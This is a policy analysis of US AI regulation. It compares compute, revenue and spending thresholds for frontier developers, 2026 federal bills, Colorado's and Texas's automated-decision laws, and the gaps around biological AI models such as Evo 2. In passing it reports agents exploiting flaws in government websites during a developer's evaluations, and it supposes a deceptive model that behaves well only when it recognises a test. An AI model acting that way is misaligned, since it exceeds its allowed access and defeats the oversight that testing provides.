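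A large developer could also try to avoid the rules by splitting into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. This objection is weaker, because courts and regulators have long dealt with such tactics. Banking regulators consider who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer. With so few firms at the frontier, a sudden split would be easy to notice. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add up the figures for a developer and its affiliates. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer therefore counts as large, even if the retailer's revenue is unrelated to AI.

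A revenue test could put a big private university with a hospital in the same class as OpenAI if it ever trained a frontier model, because such a university takes in well over $500 million a year. A test of AI spending probably would not. The New York legislature's original bill addressed this by exempting accredited universities engaged in academic research. The question is largely theoretical for now, because few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

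Enforcement against foreign developers is a more practical difficulty. California's definitions do not depend on where a developer is based, so a Chinese company that trained a frontier model could count as a frontier developer. But California's regulators would struggle to check its revenue or training records, or to collect a fine if it had no American assets. This problem is perhaps worse for company-based laws than for use-based ones, because the state can enforce a use-based law against a California business that uses the foreign model.

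### Federal bills in 2026

Congress started with the same approach as the states. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. According to ArcaMax, it defined them by gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that, for three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

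A month later, the FRONTIER Act moved closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's position by counting AI spending. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The bill went to committee on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes its three tiers, which start from the same 10^26 operations, with each tier adding to the duties of the one below.

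| Tier | Test, over the previous 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond training a frontier model | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework, annual audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

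A total of $1 billion over 36 months is about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. Cedar spends $1.8 billion over the same period but earns only $30 million, so it would stay in the lowest tier. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could therefore spend any amount and never need a safety framework. The revenue test is hard to justify here, since a firm's sales have little to do with how dangerous its unreleased models are.

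Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but could not lower them. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office said this version targeted the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated the use and deployment of AI. The bill divided power between Washington and the states partly by what was regulated, separating developers of frontier models from users of AI.

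ARI, an advocacy group, complained in August that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should set binding standards and test models before release. The criticism fits the state laws, which largely let developers write their own safety frameworks. It is slightly unfair to the FRONTIER Act, under which a licensed body would judge whether a very large developer had reduced its risks enough for the benefits to outweigh them. But the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

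Two more drafts followed in the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms, a power to block unsafe models and the removal of state AI laws. Politico then published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), it combined the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a $500 million revenue test. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

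In early December 2026, three main proposals were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have frontier models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a considerable change from the summer.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** still concentrates on developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, note that it adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.
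- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, takes the release of a model as its main object. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, covers models, developers and the activity of AI research. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally.

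The SAFE AI Act has the broadest scope of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow or how much it puts into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A compute threshold on a finished model could not do this, because the danger is how quickly one model leads to the next. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

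The draft is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. One sponsor, Sara Jacobs, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months.

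The executive branch has acted without waiting for Congress to decide what to regulate. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Officials needed no compute or revenue threshold because they dealt with particular models from companies they already knew, but other developers could not tell in advance whether they would face similar action.

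## Colorado and Texas: use-based laws for automated decisions

A landlord's screening program can wrongly reject a tenant and still fall outside the laws on frontier models. Training such a program may take less than a billionth of 10^26 FLOP, its maker may be a small firm, and one lost flat is not a catastrophe under those laws. The same is true of software that sorts job applicants, borrowers or patients. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, treats the rules for such software in Colorado, Illinois and California as a separate layer of law that depends on how people use a system, not how they build it. Colorado and Texas both attempted a broad use-based law, and both ended up with a much narrower one.

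### How a narrow system can do harm

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the scores from one widely used program with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

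The program automatically flagged patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. Black patients made up 17.7% of those flagged. When the researchers simulated a ranking without this gap, their share rose to 46.5%.

The program did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the hospital had not chosen what the program would predict.

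### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on 17 May 2024, and its duties were scheduled to begin on 1 February 2026, according to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Suppose the hospital using Birch's recruitment tool is in Denver.

The hospital would first ask whether it was making a consequential decision, and hiring a nurse clearly qualifies. The act defined the term as a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets something in one of eight areas, or on its cost or terms. The areas were education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

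The tool also had to be a high-risk system, meaning that it made the decision or was a "substantial factor" in it. Despite the term, the tool's output only had to assist the decision and be capable of changing the result. Much like the EU's high-risk list, the act exempted narrow procedural tasks and some software that looks for patterns in past decisions. But it mostly classified systems by how they were used once deployed, so a customer's choice could make a product high-risk. BSA (2024), a software industry group, asked Colorado to cover only systems that a developer had specifically designed or modified to make such decisions.

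Birch, as the developer, and the hospital, as the deployer, would both have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this discrimination to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, so a company could break the law without meaning to discriminate.

Birch would also have had to:

- give the hospital documents on the tool's purpose, training data, limitations and tests for discrimination
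- publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks
- tell the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days if it learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination

The hospital needed a risk-management programme reasonable for its size, and had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the tool. The assessment had to describe the tool's purpose and inputs, analyse the risk of discrimination, give any performance measures and explain how the hospital monitored the results. The hospital also had to tell applicants about the tool before making a decision. If it rejected a nurse, it had to give the main reasons, offer a chance to correct wrong data and generally allow an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

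An impact assessment might have caught the fault in the patient-selection program, but only if the hospital compared the program's scores with how ill the patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a hospital that checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong.

### Delay and replacement

None of the 2024 act's duties took effect, and Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that they will not. Legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general then promised not to enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending. The AI company xAI was challenging the act in court, and Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed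 the replacement on 14 May.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about over-regulation, including the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own high-risk rules. A bipartisan legislative committee recommended the new approach.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

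| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output for use in a decision about a person |
| Role in the decision | Assists it and could change the outcome | Is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Areas | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
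| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped |
| Public summary, and reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers | Dropped |
| Documents for deployers | Yes | Kept, with less detail |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons and the system's role | Description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
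| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Kept, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

The new act is broader in one respect, because its definition does not depend on whether software counts as AI and so can cover a hand-written scoring formula. It is also stricter about what counts as human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the original evidence, and not simply defer to the software.

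The most important loss is the duty to look for discrimination. The remaining provisions mostly help individuals after a bad decision. A rejected nurse can learn that software ranked her and correct a wrong date in her work history, but she cannot see how it ranked thousands of other applicants. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the patient program by comparing groups, and no single patient could have found it by asking for an explanation.

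Colorado also exempted organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA, such as hospitals, and their contractors from nearly all of the act's duties except in employment. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and some further information if software decides who gets financial help. The Denver hospital therefore has the full duties when it ranks nurses, but not when it chooses patients for extra care with a program like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

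Existing discrimination law still applies, and the 2026 act sets how courts divide fault under it. If Birch's tool led to unlawful discrimination, Birch and the hospital would each be responsible for their own share of the fault, but Birch would be liable only if the hospital had used the tool as Birch intended or advertised. Neither could use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, with an exception for developers whose customers used a tool in ways the developers had not planned for. The limit on contracts is a sensible addition, since a large supplier could otherwise push the whole risk onto a small employer.

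Enforcement of the act's own duties looks weak. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first, if it can be fixed. For the first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

### Texas moves from duties of care to a test of intent

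Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed *H.B. No. 1709* in the Texas Legislature in December 2024. Fortune (2025) contrasted it with California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risks because the Texas bill mainly concerned discrimination. *Texas Moves to Regulate AI* points out that the Texas bill did not distinguish between large and small models.

HB 1709 resembled Colorado's 2024 act but went further. It listed thirteen areas, adding criminal sentencing, utilities, transport and voting, among others. It gave duties to distributors as well as developers and deployers, but exempted small businesses. Deployers would have had to assess each high-risk system every year and suspend any system they knew did not comply. The bill also banned several uses, such as social scoring and manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. Fines ran from $50,000 to $200,000 for each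 violation that a company did not or could not correct.

Two of the bill's definitions would have undermined much of this. A system was a substantial factor only if the decision-maker weighed it "more heavily than any other factor". An employer could have kept Birch's tool out of the high-risk category by giving slightly more weight to interviews, even if the tool determined who got an interview. The bill also defined a consumer as someone acting in an individual or household context, and excluded anyone acting in an employment context. A job applicant might therefore not have counted as a protected consumer, even though the bill listed employment among the consequential decisions.

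The Texas Legislature adopted a different bill, *H.B. No. 149*. It completed the legislative process in June 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. HB 149 has no category of high-risk systems and requires no impact assessments. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Government bodies may not use AI for certain kinds of social scoring and must tell people when they are interacting with AI. Health-care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

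Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to show intent. The patient-selection program would almost certainly have been lawful under this rule, because its developer left race out and was trying to predict costs. The ban adds fairly little to existing law, because it covers only discrimination that already violates state or federal law. Its main effect is to give the attorney general another way to punish deliberate discrimination. A company has 60 days to correct the problem before it faces penalties of $10,000 to $200,000 per violation.

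Texas kept some of the questions in HB 1709. After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can ask a company for information on its system's purpose, type of training data, any performance measures and known limitations. But a company that never had to assess its system may have little to provide. Private employers also don't have to tell applicants that they use AI, so few rejected applicants would know they had something to complain about. Even those who knew might have trouble complaining, because HB 149's complaint website is for "consumers", which the law still defines to exclude people acting in an employment context.

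### The case for regulating only uses

Industry groups have made the most prominent arguments for leaving models unregulated. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) sets out the position of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Perault argues that harm happens when someone uses a technology. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but no special law tells manufacturers how to make hammers. Congress likewise did not regulate the internet's basic protocols, and left the law to deal with people who misused websites and browsers.

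Perault adds that rules for models favour large companies, which can afford dozens of lawyers, over start-ups that cannot. He argues that most harmful conduct is already illegal whether or not the offender uses AI, so governments should spend more on enforcement and train prosecutors to handle such cases. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard similarly argued in 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, that the creator of a general-purpose model cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, any more than the maker of a web browser can. Howard wanted strict rules for high-risk uses, such as health care and criminal justice.

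Regulating uses rather than models can mean a great deal of regulation or very little. Howard's position would support something like Colorado's 2024 act, which imposes duties on deployers before anyone suffers harm. Perault's is closer to Texas's law, which mainly punishes misconduct afterwards.

The hammer is also a convenient example. American law regulates how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines because buyers cannot easily check whether these products are safe. Whether a model is more like a hammer or a medicine depends on how much its user can find out about it.

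*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, makes the same case and adds that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. This is true, but it is a reason to reject only rules that start after publication. If anything, it strengthens the case for testing a model before publication, the last point at which anyone can stop it from spreading.

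The same article raises the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. A law that requires a licence to publish a model might therefore restrict speech in advance, which American courts rarely allow. Model weights are harder to classify because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument or an instruction. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. On this view, the First Amendment affects how legislators should write rules for models but does not clearly forbid such rules. Colorado also faced a case in federal court, although its law regulates uses.

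Dhar and Sedoc (2026) built a system of cooperating AI agents that values companies. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, they conclude that firm guarantees about how such systems will behave are practically impossible, and that governments and companies should therefore limit the use of AI and its consequences. Their leading example is Anthropic's admission in October 2026 that its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. But Anthropic reported that this happened during its own evaluations and internal use, where rules for customers would not have applied, so the example supports rules for developers at least as well as rules on use.

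Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, makes the more moderate claim that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. This claim is easier to defend, because the patient-selection program shows that serious harm can come from software that no frontier law covers.

### Trivial decisions

Ball and Ramakrishnan's first objection is that use-based laws cover far too many harmless activities. They accept that a bank might reasonably have to assess software that decides on loans. But HB 1709 covered any decision with a material effect on access to a job, and they read this to include the small choices that lead up to hiring someone. An employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert, or to use a language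 model to help write the job description.

Ball and Ramakrishnan probably overstate how far HB 1709 reached, because the bill covered a system only if it outweighed every other factor in a decision. That limit gave employers a decent answer to the objection. The objection applies better to Colorado's 2024 act, which required only that a system's output assist a decision and be able to change it.

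The problem comes mainly from drafting, and Colorado largely fixed it. The 2026 act excludes advertising, routine scheduling, tools used solely to draft or summarise material for human review in administrative work, and incidental or trivial uses generally. But the advertising exclusion can leave out harmful uses. If a platform showed adverts for nursing jobs mainly to young people, older nurses would lose opportunities without knowing it, and Colorado's act would not apply. The EU's high-risk list does cover targeted job adverts. Wherever legislators set the boundary, the law will leave out some harmful uses or include some harmless ones.

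Other weaknesses in the two states' laws also come from how they were written, not from the decision to regulate uses. Under a use-based law, Texas could still have prohibited unjustified disparate impact, and Colorado could have kept impact assessments and covered patient care.

Only a handful of firms develop frontier models, while thousands of employers, landlords and lenders make consequential decisions, and better drafting can do little to reduce that number. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that compliance work would discourage some of these organisations from adopting AI and lead others to leave every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a general-purpose technology brings most of its economic benefits when many people experiment with it. The large number of deployers also makes enforcement harder, especially for an office with the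 equivalent of 0.4 full-time employees.

### Faults that a user cannot find

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that users are unlikely to notice faults that arise in training, such as deceptiveness. This objection is much stronger for general-purpose models than for narrow systems. The fault in the patient-selection program also came from training, yet outside researchers found it with one hospital's records. The program gave each patient a single score, which the researchers could compare with the patient's actual health without understanding the program's internal workings. A hospital with enough data and a competent statistician could do the same, and the 2024 Colorado act might have led some hospitals to try.

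A general-purpose model has no single output to check. A model that a hospital uses to rank nurses might do so fairly in every test and still behave badly in a situation the hospital never tried. A deceptive model might also recognise the test and behave well only during it. Requiring the hospital to take more care would not solve this, because the hospital did not train the model and cannot inspect how the developer trained it. No definition of a consequential decision can remove this limitation, because it comes from regulating uses.

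Documents from developers help only a little. Colorado's 2026 act requires Birch to tell the hospital about the tool's known limitations, but this does not cover faults Birch has not discovered. Alder, whose language model performs most of the tool's functions, may have no duties to either of them. The act does not count a company as a developer if a customer built the company's general-purpose component into a decision tool without the company's knowledge.

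## Biological AI models: outside both categories

No frontier-model law covers the patient-selection program, but a use-based law could. Biological AI models usually fall outside both kinds of law. They learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or design biological molecules. Even the largest take much less compute than a leading chatbot, and researchers don't use them to decide who gets a job, a loan or a visa.

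### What biological models do

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as letters, and a protein is a chain built from about twenty. Developers can therefore train a model on these sequences much as they would train one on text, by having it predict the next letter. A model that has learned which sequences occur in nature can estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, or propose new sequences that resemble natural ones. Other biological models predict the shape of a protein or design small molecules that might work as drugs.

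Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, shows the medical value of biological AI models. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used it to build a classifier for mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The classifier separated harmful mutations from harmless ones more accurately than earlier methods. Doctors often cannot tell whether a BRCA1 mutation found in a genetic test is harmful, so a better prediction could matter a great deal to the patient.

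Attackers can use the same kind of knowledge. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the example of software that predicts which mutations might help a dangerous virus evade immunity. Vaccine designers want that prediction to prepare, and someone planning an outbreak might want it too.

Policymakers' main worry about chatbots is that they could help unskilled people do what experts can already do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that some biological tools could instead extend what experts can do, making deadlier attacks possible. Rules designed around chatbots may do little to reduce that risk.

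### Evo 2 against each law

The larger version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The token count agrees with the other details they published: 516,000 batches of 16.8 million tokens make about 8.7 trillion, and a later phase of training on longer sequences added 0.6 trillion. The standard formula then gives:

C ≈ 6 × (4.03 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

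Brixi and colleagues publish the same figure. It is an estimate, because Evo 2 has an unusual architecture and the formula leaves out the extra work of processing long sequences. But the true total would have to be more than four times the estimate to reach the next threshold.

| Law | Test | Result for Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, biological clause (revoked) | More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequences | Covered, at about 22 times the threshold |
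| EU, general-purpose models | Generality, which the guidelines judge by 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Enough compute, but the output is DNA |
| EU, systemic risk | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Less than a quarter of the threshold |
| EU, high-risk systems | Listed use or regulated product | Not covered as a research tool |
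| California and New York | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | About 2% of the threshold |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Decisions about people in seven areas | Not covered |

The smaller version of Evo 2 has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP. It would have been just below even the executive order's threshold for biological models.

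### Why more compute would not settle it

If the Arc Institute trained a successor with fifty times as much compute, it would use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed every threshold in the table. It might still not be a frontier model under California law, which covers only foundation models designed for "generality of output". The EU's duties likewise apply only to general-purpose models, however much compute was used to train them.

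It is unclear whether a model of DNA is general in this sense. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley et al., 2024) quotes a recital of the AI Act under which a model shows significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning without human labels. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned this way. Its developers call its abilities "generalist", and it scores mutations in proteins and RNA, finds the boundaries of genes and writes DNA sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome.

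On the other hand, all of these tasks involve DNA or what cells make from it. Like the weather model that the European Commission's guidelines exclude, Evo 2 is a large scientific model with a specialised output, so the Commission would probably exclude it too. But the guidelines are not binding, and the published argument that the Commission could designate the protein model ESM3 would apply about equally well to Evo 2, which took roughly twice as much compute to train.

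Even if Evo 2 counted as a general-purpose model, its developers would need to provide only a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because it is open-source. They would not have to test whether it could help someone make a pathogen. That testing would be required only if the Commission designated Evo 2 as a systemic risk, on the grounds that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The comparison would be hard to make, because Evo 2 may well beat a leading chatbot at scoring mutations but cannot write text.

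In California and the EU, only developers of frontier models or of models with systemic risk have to consider whether their models could help with biological weapons. Oddly, such a developer must check what its chatbot can explain about viruses, while the developer of a model that works directly on genomes has no such duty.

The EU's high-risk list does not cover biological models either, since it does not include scientific research or biotechnology. If a company built Evo 2 into a genetic test for cancer risk, EU law on diagnostic devices would probably make that product high-risk. The Act would then cover the medical use but not the use of the model to make pathogens, because nobody markets a product for that purpose.

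A test of company size would miss most developers of biological AI models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented models, although companies are more prominent among the best known. Few university laboratories could approach the threshold of $1 billion in annual AI spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute.

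### The threshold of 10^23

The US executive order of October 2023 did cover some biological models. Its threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred models soon afterwards to see which ones the clause covered. Only one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, clearly exceeded the threshold. Training its 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers were Tsinghua University and a Chinese company, so the US government would have struggled to make them report anything. However, more than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and training compute in the field had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years.

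In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov looked at more than 360 models in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found that the rapid scaling had happened mostly between 2017 and 2021, followed by a relative slowdown. A threshold that seemed about to cover a dozen models a year may therefore have covered only a few.

The word "primarily" also left a gap. Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, learned from databases of genes and proteins, but most of its training data was text, so the clause probably did not apply to it. Epoch AI calculated that a developer could include every known protein sequence, about 7 billion, in the training data of a 10^25 FLOP language model. Biology would still be a minority of the data, and the model would fall below the general threshold of 10^26. Yet it might be better at biology than the smaller models that had to report.

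Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The new administration warned in its AI Action Plan that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" (quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*). But no federal rule for biological models has replaced the one in the order. The state laws set no separate threshold for these models, and Evo 2 is also well below the general thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and the draft bill that Anthropic circulated.

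### Whether compute finds the risky models

Congress could restore the lower threshold, but it is doubtful that compute identifies the biological models that matter. GovAI considers it an open question whether compute predicts the abilities of biological tools the way it does for chatbots. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models, accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and expect other rules to address some of those risks.

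More recent evidence mostly supports the doubters. Epoch AI often focuses on compute in its work on other kinds of AI, but it gave compute less weight in its new survey of biological AI because the amount and quality of data seem to limit progress more. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. One benchmark study from November 2025 found this for predicting gene activity. A small specialised model can therefore be more capable than a large one, contrary to the assumption behind compute thresholds.

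RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to assess the risk directly in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 for assessment, aiming for a variety of tasks and designs. They gave each tool they assessed a score that combined its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability.

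| Result | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber, case-by-case follow-up | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

More than 60% of the 13 red tools were open-source. This may partly reflect the scoring, since a tool that anyone can download is more available. The percentages also cover only 57 advanced tools that the researchers picked, so they don't show that a quarter of all biological AI is dangerous. Still, the index is more useful to a regulator than a compute figure, because it distinguishes between tools by what they can do. Enforcement would be hard, since the full set of tools comes from 76 countries.

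Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them, so the index will soon be out of date. RAND is now building an observatory that will search for new tools automatically and help experts decide which to assess first. RAND will publish summaries and share the details with governments. A separate calculator will let developers estimate the risk of their own tools, though RAND does not intend the result as a safety certificate.

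Epoch AI looked at what developers do about the risk. Its survey began with about 34,000 papers, which language models filtered down to 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024. Staff reviewed the 72 most notable by hand. The survey included general chatbots as well, and these account for most of the precautions it found:

- 3.2% of all the models had any documented safeguard, such as filtered training data, limits on access or blocked outputs.
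- Among frontier language models the figure was 95%. Among all the others it was 1.4%, or about 17 models.
- 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3% had a test for dangerous abilities.

These figures could be slightly too low. Staff checked every safeguard the software reported, but they did not check every paper in which it found none, and developers may take precautions without writing about them. The 2025 survey by Villalobos and Atanasov also found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, but it concentrated on leading models, so its figure is not directly comparable.

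A low rate of safeguards is not alarming in itself. A model that predicts how well the body absorbs a drug probably needs none, and even among the advanced tools, the RAND index recommended no immediate action on half. A lack of safeguards on the 13 red tools would be worrying, but the published figures do not show how many of those have any.

One problem with restoring the threshold of 10^23, judging by the surveys, is that the rule would apply mainly to developers who had already taken the most care. The few biological models above the threshold include Evo 2 and ESM3, whose developers removed some dangerous sequences from the training data of the versions they released. Villalobos and Atanasov also found that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards.

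### The burden on research

Covering every biological model would solve that problem but create a bigger one, because more than a thousand research groups, many without a lawyer or compliance officer, would have to study the rules for the sake of perhaps a few dozen tools. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey are adaptations of existing ones, including 58 built on the ESM-2 family of protein models. Legislators would have to decide whether a doctoral student who adapts such a model for one enzyme counts as the developer of a new one.

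Open release also has scientific value. Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's weights, code and training data, and argue that this lets other researchers examine the model, reproduce the results and build on them. A licence requirement would probably slow such research, and delays in medical research also harm people, even if nobody can identify them.

Teran's interviews with experts suggest that the safeguards on general-purpose coding agents already often block legitimate work in biology. The interviews do not measure how often this happens or how much research time scientists lose, and AI companies adopted these safeguards voluntarily. They suggest that badly targeted controls can hinder research, but do not prove that all controls are too burdensome.

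### How much the tools would help an attacker

The case for regulating biological models also depends on how much they would help someone who meant harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on chatbots and biological tools and found it immature and often speculative. It concluded that neither posed an immediate risk at the time. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies found that biological models had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. They also found that no available tool could design a new working virus from scratch, and that the data to train one did not exist.

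Part of this is already out of date. Zakaria reports that researchers have since used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. They cannot infect people, and designing a virus that can is much harder. Teran notes that in recent tests, the models were poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses unlike those in their training data.

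Another obstacle is that someone has to make a promising sequence before it can harm anyone, and making it takes equipment, materials and skill. This is a good reason to doubt that a biological model would help a beginner much. It is a weaker reason to doubt that one would help a trained biologist or a government programme, the users GovAI's argument is about.

General-purpose AI may also reduce the skill required to use biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes how an agent can choose a suitable biological tool, run it and explain the results in ordinary language. In recent tests, agents could already do the first steps of this process with several tools. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, with software that connects it to more than 50 scientific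 tools and data sources. OpenAI limits access to approved users.

The law would treat the two parts of such a combination differently. If Alder's language model exceeded the EU threshold, Alder would have to consider how the model might help with a biological attack, including by operating other software. The university that published the biological tool would have no equivalent duty. This division is workable as long as people need the language model to use the tool, but an expert can use the tool without it.

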